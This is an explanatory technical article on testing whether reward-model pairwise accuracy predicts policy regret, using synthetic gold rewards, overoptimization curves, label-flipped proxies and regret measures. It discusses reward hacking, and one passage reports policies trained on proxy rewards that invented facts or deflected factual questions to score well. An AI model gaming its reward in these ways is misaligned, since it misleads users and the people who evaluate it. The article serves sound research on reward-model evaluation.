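# Testing reward model evaluation against policy regret with a synthetic gold reward

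## What a regret-based test of reward model evaluation is

A regret-based test of reward model evaluation is an experiment that checks whether the usual score for reward models predicts anything about the language models that developers train with them. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the response. The usual score is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the reward model ranks two responses in the same order as people do. In the experiment, a second, known reward model replaces people's judgments. The researcher optimises a language model against several imperfect reward models and measures the regret, which is how much reward, as scored by the known model, is lost because of each one's imperfections. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2025) reports such an experiment with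 ten reward models.

### Reward models and their uses

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, rate them with the reward model, and use the ratings to optimise the language model. Researchers call the language model a policy because it assigns a probability to every response it could give to a prompt. The base policy is the language model before the final step.

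The training data for the reward model are pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, then turns two reward scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward model. Training adjusts $r$ so that the formula gives high probability to the annotators' choices. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for one pair as $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$, which is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one and keeps growing as the rejected response's score rises above the chosen one's.

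The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of preference and a lead of two points means 88%, whether the scores are 1 and 3 or 101 and 103. A score of 4 from one reward model therefore isn't comparable to a score of 4 from another, so comparing reward models requires looking at how they order responses or first putting their scores on a common scale.

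Developers optimise against a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Policy gradient training also uses the reward model to score the policy's responses, but then updates the policy's weights to make responses with above-average scores more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known version. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) also lists RLOO and GRPO, which differ from PPO mainly in how they determine which scores are above average.

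Both methods move the policy away from where it started. The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the optimised policy and $\pi_0$ the base policy. It is zero when the two give every response the same probability, and it becomes large when the optimised policy often produces responses that the base policy almost never would. For best-of-n there is a ready formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With n = 1,000 that comes to about 6 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and with n = 60,000 to about 10, so sixty times the sampling buys only four more nats.

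Policy gradient training is not slowed in this way, because each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that policy gradient training used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard two different methods have optimised. Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

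A reward model is an estimate, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will find responses that score well for reasons people do not care about. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. The reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls. In their experiments, the true reward typically rose at first and then declined. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable in RLHF because the reward signal is itself a learned model.

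### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the fraction of response pairs with a known correct order for which the reward model's scores match that order. The five pairs below are invented. The gold reward is the reward function that an experiment treats as the truth. The two proxies are imperfect reward models, of the kind a developer would have.

| Prompt | Gold reward of A | Gold reward of B | Proxy 1 prefers | Proxy 2 prefers |
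| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | A | A |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | B | B |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | B (wrong) | A |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.0 | A | B (wrong) |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | B | B |

Each proxy orders four pairs out of five correctly, so each has a pairwise accuracy of 80% and a pairwise error of 20%. A coin toss would average 50%.

Suppose A and B are the two samples in a best-of-2 run. Picking at random would give an average gold reward of 0.98 per prompt, and picking by the gold reward itself would give 1.64. Picking by Proxy 1 gives 1.62, because the only pair it misranks has nearly equal gold rewards. Picking by Proxy 2 gives 1.04, hardly better than random, because it misranks the pair with the widest gap. Policy regret is the gold reward lost by optimising for a proxy instead of for the gold reward. It is 0.02 per prompt for Proxy 1 and 0.60 for Proxy 2, although both proxies have the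 same accuracy.

Five pairs exaggerate the effect. Over thousands of pairs, every proxy could make about the same mix of serious and trivial mistakes, and accuracy would then predict regret quite well. But the definition of accuracy doesn't guarantee this because, as Shang and colleagues point out, it counts every wrong ordering as equally harmful.

They also explain why accuracy became the main measure anyway. It requires only preference labels, which human annotators can supply, and not the true reward function, so a benchmark is easy to build and run. *RewardBench* (2024), on which Wen and colleagues measure accuracy, is a collection of prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Malik and colleagues ran more than 100 reward models on its successor, which mostly sets one correct response against three wrong ones and so lowers the score of a random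 guesser from 50% to 25%.

### Why human preferences cannot settle the matter

A developer who picks a reward model from a leaderboard wants it to produce a good policy. The direct check would be to train a policy with every candidate and compare the results, but the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls this often infeasible because it takes too much compute. Wen and colleagues add that when a policy is bad, the developer can't tell whether the reward model was poor or the optimisation failed for some other reason.

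Accuracy has a mixed record when researchers check it directly by training policies. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately with each of two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had comparable scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This single comparison shows that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens.

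*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) covers more models and reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse policies after RLHF. Restricting the comparison to the top models probably matters, since a correlation can easily weaken or change sign within a narrow range of scores.

Malik and colleagues are more favourable to benchmarks. Scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n sampling results. For PPO, they found the scores helpful but not sufficient, because performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses "proxy gap" for this difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces.

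*R-Align* and Malik et al. rate the finished policies with other benchmarks, which are also imperfect stand-ins for human preference. If accuracy and the final rating disagree, either could be wrong.

Regret would be a cleaner measure. It compares the trained policy with the ideal one, which the optimiser would have produced by training on the true reward directly. Nobody can compute regret when human preferences are the truth, because those preferences come as a finite set of comparisons rather than a function the optimiser can call, and a reward model fitted to the comparisons is another proxy.

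Having people do the scoring is too expensive. In the best-of-n runs of Wen and colleagues, the policy generates 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts, so human raters would have to judge about 3.5 million responses just to find the best ones. Gao and colleagues had faced the same problem earlier, because the effects were small and they needed many measurements, each requiring many labels.

Their way round it was to let a fixed reward model play the part of the human labellers, and Wen and colleagues follow them. Once the truth is a model, a researcher can score any response with it at the price of some computation. The researcher can also hand it to the optimiser, which yields a reference policy to stand in for the ideal one. The loss then takes a subtraction. (How to choose this gold reward, and how to make proxies that are wrong in realistic ways, is a problem of its own.)

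In a recent experiment of this type, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026, *Rent-Seeking Language Models*) trained policies against proxies of matched accuracy and tracked the gold reward alongside. The gold reward levelled off, and 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward did not correspond to any gold reward. Despite their matched accuracy, the proxies led to different failures. One gave high scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of probes. The other rewarded a show of diligence, and policies trained on it deflected factual questions in 67% to 98% of cases.

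### Testing the test

Gao and colleagues used their gold reward to study how the gold score changes during overoptimisation, and how that curve depends on the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. Wen and colleagues used the same method to test whether a developer can use a number computed before any optimisation, such as pairwise accuracy, to predict how large the regret will be afterwards.

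That makes the test a meta-evaluation. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes meta-evaluation as the study of how we evaluate evaluators, and traces its popularity in language processing to a series of yearly machine translation contests. Callison-Burch and colleagues began promoting the practice there in 2007 as a regular check on the automatic metrics that score translations. Here, the test evaluates the accuracy score, and the reward models are test material. Wen and colleagues deliberately damage most of theirs by corrupting the training labels to different degrees. A proxy with low accuracy and high regret is evidence in favour of the accuracy score, while two proxies with the same accuracy and very different regret are evidence against it.

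The scheme of Wen and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a proxy reward model on preference data.
2. Measure its error, by comparing it with the gold reward on a test set of prompts and responses. With pairwise accuracy as the measure, this means counting the pairs that the two order alike.
3. Optimise the base policy against the proxy, with best-of-n sampling or PPO. Do the same against the gold reward, with identical settings, to get the reference policy.
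4. Measure the regret, by scoring both policies with the gold reward on a set of test prompts and working out how far the first falls short of the second.

The third step uses identical settings to address the complaint that you can't tell from a bad policy what made it bad. Both policies start from the same weights and go through the same procedure, so any gap between them comes from the difference between the two rewards, apart from chance variation between runs.

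One pass through the four steps yields one error and one regret. Repeating the steps with different proxies yields many such pairs, and the correlation across them shows how well the error predicts the regret. Wen and colleagues look for the way of measuring error that gives the highest correlation. They vary the test set on which they judge the reward model, the formula that turns its scores into an error, and the prompts on which they judge the final policy, while holding the rest of the procedure fixed. The test cannot show that the gold reward matches what people actually want.

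## Choosing the gold reward and building the proxy reward models

The test needs a gold reward and a set of proxies that disagree with it. The kind of disagreement matters as much as its frequency, as the two invented proxies with 80% accuracy showed. The method used to build the proxies therefore determines their mistakes and, to some extent, the experiment's results. The main designs differ in where the proxies' training labels come from.

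| Design | Source of the proxies' training labels | Why proxies differ from the gold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large gold, smaller proxies | The gold itself | Too few parameters or too few labels |
| Peers in rotation | One preference dataset, shared with the gold | The experimenter flips some of the labels |
| Public reward models | Whatever each developer used | An unknown mixture of causes |

### A large gold and smaller proxies

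Gao and colleagues took as their gold the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Their proxies had the same GPT-3 architecture and ran from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (They trained two even smaller ones, which ranked pairs at close to chance, and left them out.)

To make training data, they sampled two responses to each prompt from the policy, scored both with the gold reward, and marked the higher-scoring one as chosen, however close the scores were. They labeled 100,000 pairs this way and held out 10% for validation. Drawing labels at random according to the gold reward's confidence gave noisier results. Because the training labels always match the gold reward's ranking, a proxy that misranks a pair is either too small to reproduce the gold reward's scoring or was trained on too few comparisons, at 90,000, to determine it.

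Gao and colleagues then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and fitted curves to the gold reward. They set the gold reward of the base policy to zero and measured distance from it as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. The curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold reward climbs at first and $\beta$ is how strongly overoptimization drags it down. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For PPO the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and the gain is gone about 2.7 times as far out. The PPO formula can't be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues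 acknowledge. The best-of-n formula has better support. They chose it after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it on a run with n up to 60,000.

Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. For PPO, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ changed, falling as the proxy grew. So PPO initially improves the policy about equally well with a small proxy as with a large one, but the gold reward starts to fall sooner with the small one.

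Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation then produces answers that are longer than is useful. A proxy with too little capacity or data tends to make this kind of error. It learns a rule that works on ordinary responses but fails on extreme ones, which optimisation makes common.

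They also varied the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed near chance. They had expected two proxies with equal validation loss to be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. Wen and colleagues later ask a similar question about accuracy.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, use the same design with a newer kind of reward model. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes which is better, instead of scoring each one. Their gold reward model is Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories and then frozen. The preferred story in each pair is the one with more votes, so people did not compare the two stories side by side. On 1,000 held-out pairs, the gold model picked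 the higher-voted story 79% of the time. It then labelled nearly 22,000 other story pairs, and Raychev and colleagues used those labels to train Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Each size of proxy had two versions. The answer-only version learned to output "A" or "B" through supervised fine-tuning. The thinking version wrote out its reasoning first and was trained with GRPO, which rewarded it for giving the same answer as the gold reward. On held-out story pairs, the thinking version agreed with the gold reward more often than the answer-only version at every size.

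The optimiser was online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only verdicts, not scores. The policy writes two stories for a prompt, and the proxy compares them twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts cancel out, the pair can't be used. Otherwise the update makes the winning story more likely and the losing one less likely, relative to a frozen reference policy. The gold reward doesn't give scores either, so Raychev and colleagues used it to compare stories from different policies head to head and turned the results into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

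Although it was less accurate, the answer-only proxy trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Its average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because only five of the eight 95% intervals exclude zero, and each configuration was trained only once, so the intervals don't include variation between runs. The two versions of the proxy differ in training method as well as in whether they reason.

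A comparison within one training run avoids that last problem. Raychev and colleagues saved seven checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter thinking proxy as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy with each. The checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final one. A three-point difference in one run is weak evidence, but the direction is the same as in the main comparison.

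Overoptimization also occurred here. In the run with a thinking proxy and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy's rating by its own proxy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. Larger proxies generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. The study includes no policy trained on the gold reward itself, so its results are enough to rank the proxies but not to calculate regret for any of them.

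### Peers in rotation

With a single fixed gold reward, testing ten proxies takes eleven optimisation runs, one on each proxy and one on the gold for reference. This yields ten data points, each pairing a proxy's error with its regret. Wen and colleagues instead train ten reward models and optimise one policy against each. Any of the ten can then be the gold, with the other nine as its proxies and the policy already trained on it as the reference policy. Ten runs therefore give 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of gold and proxy, and so 90 data points, which would take 91 runs with a fixed gold.

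All ten models start from Llama-3-8B-instruct, which is also the base policy. The training data combine eight public preference datasets, some labeled by humans and some by GPT-4. Wen and colleagues kept only single-turn conversations, removed duplicate prompts and very long samples, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses, presumably so that a model couldn't do well by scoring responses by their length. This left 112,400 pairs, of which they set aside 7,052 for validation. The training loss also includes a small penalty on large scores, which keeps each model's scores near zero.

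The ten models differ only in the share of training labels that Wen and colleagues flipped at random, with shares that include 0% and 15%. The flips are nested, so any label flipped for one model is also flipped for every noisier model. Training sets with 10% and 15% of labels flipped therefore disagree on 5% of pairs. If the flips were independent, they would disagree on 22% (10% plus 15%, minus twice the 1.5% flipped in both). Nesting orders the models from clean to noisy, with each model's training labels most similar to those of its neighbours.

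Flipping labels does less damage to a reward model than one might expect. Suppose annotators prefer response A with probability $P$. After flipping a share $a$ of the labels at random, A is the chosen response with probability

$$a + (1 - 2a)P.$$

With 15% of labels flipped, a 90% preference for A becomes 78% and a 60% preference becomes 57%. A stays ahead in both cases, as it would with any share of flipped labels below one half. With unlimited data, a model trained on flipped labels would therefore rank responses in nearly the same order, with smaller score gaps. With about 105,000 training pairs, the order does change because the network fits some of the wrong labels. The changes should fall mostly on pairs with a small gap in gold reward, where choosing the wrong response loses little reward.

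The 90 pairs also provide fewer than 90 independent observations, because pairwise accuracy is symmetric. If model 3 matches model 7 on 80% of comparisons, model 7 also matches model 3 on 80%. So there are only 45 distinct accuracies, each with two regrets. Wen and colleagues note that the regrets show no obvious symmetry, so the same accuracy can come with a different regret depending on which model serves as the gold reward.

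A more serious worry is that as the proxy models' training labels go from clean to noisy, accuracy and probably most other measures of quality change together. A measure could track regret well in such a set only because it detects label noise, and still be of little help in choosing between two reward models that differ in architecture, data and size.

Wen and colleagues tried two other ways of making the models differ. In one, they trained reward models from pretrained and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the other, they split the training data into ten parts and trained the first model on one part, the second on two, and so on up to all ten. Accuracy predicted best-of-n regret considerably less well when they varied the amount of data than when they varied the Qwen model. They suggest this may be because the models trained on different amounts of data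 were so similar. The ninth and tenth models, for example, had nine of the ten parts in common.

Because models of different sizes take turns as the gold reward, the gold is the smaller model in about half of the pairs. A 72-billion-parameter proxy can therefore be judged against a 0.5-billion-parameter gold model. Regret can be calculated the same way in these pairs, but they may not resemble practice, where developers worry that reward models are too simple to capture human preferences.

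### Public reward models

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) insist on using the stronger model as gold. They use Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model that was among the best on RewardBench. They sample two responses per prompt from a fine-tuned policy, label each pair with the gold model, and train a proxy of the same size as the policy on those labels. The tasks are summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions.

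Skywork was the gold reward for policies and proxies of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. For those of 2.8 and 3 billion, Ono and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, because they thought the gold must be more capable than the proxy. This makes sense when the proxy learns from the gold's labels, since a proxy capable enough to copy the gold almost perfectly leaves hardly any regret to measure.

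If the gold reward changes between small and large policies, their results can't be compared directly. When Ono and colleagues rescored the same 1-billion-parameter policies with GPT-4.1 Nano, the win rate of their own method against human-written summaries rose from 60% to 78.5%, although the order of the methods they rescored stayed the same. A curve of policy quality against model size would mix the effect of changing the gold reward with the effect of size. Using a commercial model as the gold reward also makes regret expensive to measure, because every response sampled in training the reference policy requires a paid query.

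Public reward models can be the proxies instead, with a separate strong model as gold. This needs no reward model training and, of the designs, is closest to a developer's real choice between finished models on a leaderboard. Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment without a gold reward. They measured the accuracy of various open-source reward models on RewardBench, used each for best-of-32 sampling from Llama-3-Instruct, and had GPT-4o grade the chosen answers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models. Reward models with higher accuracy tended to lead to better grades, but the relationship was uneven. They didn't optimise a policy against GPT-4o's grades, so they had no reference policy for calculating regret.

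With a proper gold reward, the results would be hard to interpret because none of the public reward models was trained on the gold's labels. A public model may disagree with the gold because the model is too small, because its annotators were careless, or because they followed guidelines that reflect different preferences. Accuracy counts all three as errors, including the difference in preferences. If such an experiment found a weak link between accuracy and regret, it would be hard to tell which kind of disagreement was responsible.

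### How the errors differ

A toy example from Ono and colleagues shows why the kind of error matters. It has eight possible responses, each described by six features. The gold and proxy rewards both give the first three features a weight of 1 each, but the gold gives the other three −0.1 each and the proxy gives them 0.4. Six of the responses use only the first three features, and both rewards place each of these on the same side of average. The other two responses use only the last three features, and the proxy scores them highest even though they are below average under the gold. Ordinary policy gradient training converges on those two responses, and the gold reward collapses.

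In that example, the proxy is right about six of the eight responses, yet optimising against it still produces the wrong policy. A proxy with flipped labels could easily be wrong just as often, but its mistakes would be scattered over many unrelated responses, making it harder for optimisation to find a direction in which they all add up.

This suggests a rough ordering of the designs. Flipped labels cause nearly random errors, so accuracy has a good chance of predicting regret. Size gaps cause systematic errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the base policy. Ono and colleagues observed this under Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO, where the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter proxy on the policy's current responses dropped towards 50%. Accuracy measured beforehand did not predict this drop, because it was measured on responses the policy no longer produced. Public models presumably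 have both kinds of error in unknown proportions. None of the designs produces only one kind, because even a model trained on flipped labels has limited capacity and can learn a bad rule of thumb from the unflipped labels.

### Shared blind spots

The toy example also shows how an experiment can miss a failure altogether. Suppose people dislike the last two responses, but the gold, like the proxy, has a weight of 0.4 on the features those responses use. The policy converges on the same two responses as before. The gold now scores them highly, so the experiment records a success.

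More generally, let $h$ be the reward that would reflect what people want, and suppose the gold and the proxy share a bias $b$ and have separate errors of their own:

$$r_{\text{gold}} = h + b + e_{\text{gold}}, \qquad r_{\text{proxy}} = h + b + e_{\text{proxy}}.$$

The gold reward minus the proxy reward is $e_{\text{gold}} - e_{\text{proxy}}$, because the shared error $b$ cancels. The policy trained on the proxy and the reference policy trained on the gold will both optimize for $b$. If the separate errors are small, the two policies score about the same and the measured regret is close to zero, even when both have drifted far from what people want. The term $e_{\text{gold}}$ can instead increase the measured regret, since a proxy is penalized for not sharing the gold's own errors, but this effect at least shows up in the measurements.

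A shared bias is most likely when the gold and proxy reward models come from the same pretrained model. Wen and colleagues use one pretrained model for all ten of their models and for their policy. Gao and colleagues use GPT-3 models for both the gold and the proxies, and Raychev and colleagues use Qwen3 models for both. Bias that a proxy picks up from the gold's labels is less of a problem, because a real reward model also picks up the habits of its human labellers. Bias from a common pretrained model has no such counterpart, because human labellers don't share a pretrained model with the reward model.

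The size of the effect is unclear. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their synthetic setting might not carry over to real ones because reward models correlate substantially with each other. Ono and colleagues cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that optimising a policy against an ensemble of reward models gave no protection against spurious features that all the models rewarded.

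Raychev and colleagues suspect something similar in their own results. As the policy's stories become less like the Reddit stories, the fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the original Qwen3 models. The gold is also an answer-only model, so part of the answer-only proxies' advantage could come from falling back in the same way as the gold. Raychev and colleagues propose to test this by comparing the gold with the plain Qwen3-32B on human stories and on early and late policy outputs, but haven't done so. Repetition in the policy's stories gives the suspicion some weight. With a policy and an answer-only proxy of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak gold rating began with the same line. The gold can't penalise this repetition because it compares only two stories for one prompt at a time.

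The obvious precaution is to build the gold reward model on a different model family from the proxies. Ono and colleagues do this in their smaller runs, with a Llama gold model and Pythia or Qwen2.5 proxies. This probably helps, though different families are still trained on much of the same internet text.

A bias shared by the gold reward and the proxy distorts both measured accuracy and measured regret. The proxy's accuracy comes out too high, because gold and proxy make the same mistakes on the test pairs, and its regret comes out too low. If the two shifted by similar amounts for every proxy, the correlation between them might still hold. They may well not, because a bias that hardly shows on ordinary test pairs can dominate once a policy has been optimized towards it. The experiment then misses some of the worst failures, which are also the ones accuracy is least able to predict, so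 accuracy looks like a more reliable predictor of regret than it is.

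## Optimising against each proxy and computing the regret

The researcher optimises the base policy against each proxy and computes the resulting loss in gold reward. A loss of 0.3 is hard to interpret by itself, because it could be most of the achievable gain or a small part of it, and it could grow or shrink if the optimiser ran for longer.

### From the ideal regret to the normalised drop ratio

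Wen and colleagues start from a definition in reinforcement learning theory. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average gold reward of the responses from policy $\pi$, and let $\lambda$ be the KL divergence between the trained policy and the base policy $\pi_0$. The regret of the trained policy is

$$\text{Reg}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')},$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over all policies with a KL divergence below $\lambda$. The best policy within that limit has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. Without the limit, the trained policy would have to compete with one that always gives the gold reward's favourite response, however strange, which no realistic optimiser would find.

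Nobody can compute this for a language model, although a formula for the best policy exists. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give it for the closely related problem in which each nat of KL divergence costs $\beta$ units of reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Turning this into actual probabilities requires a sum over every response the model could write. Samples from the base policy can approximate that sum only while the KL divergence is small. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* helps explain why. If a policy is the base policy restricted to some subset of responses, its KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the base policy's probability of landing in that subset. At 6 nats, about one base policy sample in 400 lands in the subset, but at 20 nats only one in nearly 500 million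 does.

The other terms are no easier to compute. Finding the worst policy would require a second search, for low gold reward. With policy gradient training, the researcher also learns $\lambda$ only after the run, because KL divergence results from training and isn't set in advance.

Two substitutions make the calculation possible. Let the policy that the same optimiser produces from the gold reward, $\pi_{\text{gold}}$, stand in for the best policy, and let the base policy stand in for the worst. The regret is then the share of the achievable gain that the proxy loses. One minus that share is the normalised drop ratio (NDR) of Wen and colleagues:

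$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Suppose the base policy has an average gold reward of 0.20. Optimising the gold reward raises it to 1.20, and optimising a proxy raises it to 0.90. The proxy run gains 0.70, compared with 1.00 for the gold run, so the NDR is 0.7 and 30% of the gain is lost. If the worst policy within the KL limit had a gold reward of −0.80, and the gold run had found the best policy, the original definition would give a regret of 0.30 / 2.00, or 15%. The original regret always lies between 0 and 1, while the NDR is negative when the optimised policy is worse than the base policy.

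Despite the name "drop ratio", a high NDR means a small drop in gold reward. Wen and colleagues use the NDR as their measure of regret, so when they report that accuracy is "positively related to policy regret", they mean that accuracy rises with the NDR. More accurate proxies therefore lose less gold reward, which is the opposite of the phrase's literal meaning.

### Selection regret and win-rate regret

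The NDR shows how much one proxy loses. A developer with several finished reward models may care more about the cost of trusting a benchmark to choose between them. Shang and colleagues measure this as

$$\text{selection regret} = 100 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}}},$$

where $R_{\text{best}}$ is the largest gain in gold reward from any of the candidates and $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the gain from the candidate with the highest benchmark score. Here is an invented example with three reward models:

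| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Gain in gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 85% | 0.50 |
| B | 82% | 0.80 |
| C | 75% | 0.60 |

The benchmark ranks A first, but B would have been best, so the selection regret is 100 × (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.80 = 37.5%. A benchmark that ranked B first would have a selection regret of zero, regardless of how it ordered A and C.

This formula doesn't use a run optimised against the gold reward, which saves compute but hides any weakness that all the candidates share. If optimising the gold reward directly would have gained 2.00, even B achieves only 40% of the possible gain, yet picking B gives zero selection regret. Selection regret also depends on only two of the gains, so it is sensitive to noise. Shang and colleagues average three training runs for each of their 13 reward models, but the largest of 13 noisy averages still tends to be somewhat too high,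 which raises the measured selection regret.

Both measures treat differences in gold reward as meaningful quantities. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that they are, because reward models learn from comparisons, which only establish an order. They use the win rate instead. A policy's win rate is how often a response drawn from it has a higher gold reward than one drawn from the base policy, with ties counting as half a win. Win-rate regret is the win rate of a good comparator policy minus that of the policy under test. In this kind of experiment, the natural comparator is the policy trained on the gold reward. If it beats the base policy 95% of the time and the proxy's policy does so 85% of the time, the win-rate regret is 10 percentage points.

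The win rate stays the same under any transformation of the gold reward that keeps the order of responses. However, it ignores margins and has a ceiling. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n can win at most n/(n+1) of comparisons with the base policy, and a run against the gold reward with n = 1,280 can get close to that limit of 99.9%. Two strong policies could both be near the ceiling with very different gold rewards. Replacing the base policy with a stronger opponent helps, and Sriraman and Block extend their analysis to that case.

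### The best-of-n runs

Best-of-n makes the calculation simple because it requires no training. Wen and colleagues sample 1,280 responses from the base policy for each of the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench, and score every response with all ten reward models. To simulate optimisation against one model, they take its highest-scoring response to each prompt and average the scores that another model, acting as the gold reward, gave to those responses. The reference policy uses the responses that the gold reward scored highest. All 90 NDRs can be computed from the same table of scores.

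It also shows what a smaller n would have done. Drawing many random groups of n responses and averaging the winners would work but waste samples. An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), on an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, has a better method, which averages over every possible group of n at once. Sort the $N$ responses to a prompt by proxy score, from $S_1$ (lowest) to $S_N$ (highest). The response $S_i$ wins a group exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it, so the average gold reward of the winners is

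$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; r_{\text{gold}}(S_i).$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated sampling. For example, four responses might have gold rewards of 0.3, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, in order of rising proxy score. For n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The second response has the higher proxy score in one pair, the third in two and the fourth in three, so the estimate is (0.1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5) / 6 = 0.57. The estimate is 0.45 for n = 1, 0.60 for n = 3 and 0.50 for n = 4. The drop from n = 3 to n = 4 shows overoptimization, since the response with the highest proxy score does not have the highest gold reward.

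At n = N there is only one group, so the estimator is the gold reward of the top response. With 1,280 samples per prompt, the estimate for n = 1,280 is not averaged within a prompt, and its precision depends on the large number of prompts. The estimates for n = 10 or n = 100 are much less noisy.

The KL divergence at n = 1,280 is log 1,280 − 1,279/1,280, or about 6.2 nats. Wen and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, in which the same divergence is about 8.9 bits, so their distances need converting before anyone compares them with those of Gao and colleagues. (Both terms need converting. Changing only the logarithm gives 9.3, which is neither nats nor bits.)

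The formula is an upper bound, and Beirami and colleagues disprove the common claim that it is exact. In their counterexample, the base policy has two equally likely responses. Selection can at most return the better one every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when nearly all the samples are different. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For n = 1,280, this guarantees an error below 0.1 nats if every response has a probability below about 3 in 100 million. Most paragraph-length answers should be far less likely than that, but a stock refusal to an unsafe request may be more likely, so the policy may have moved much less than 6.2 nats on some of RewardBench's safety prompts.

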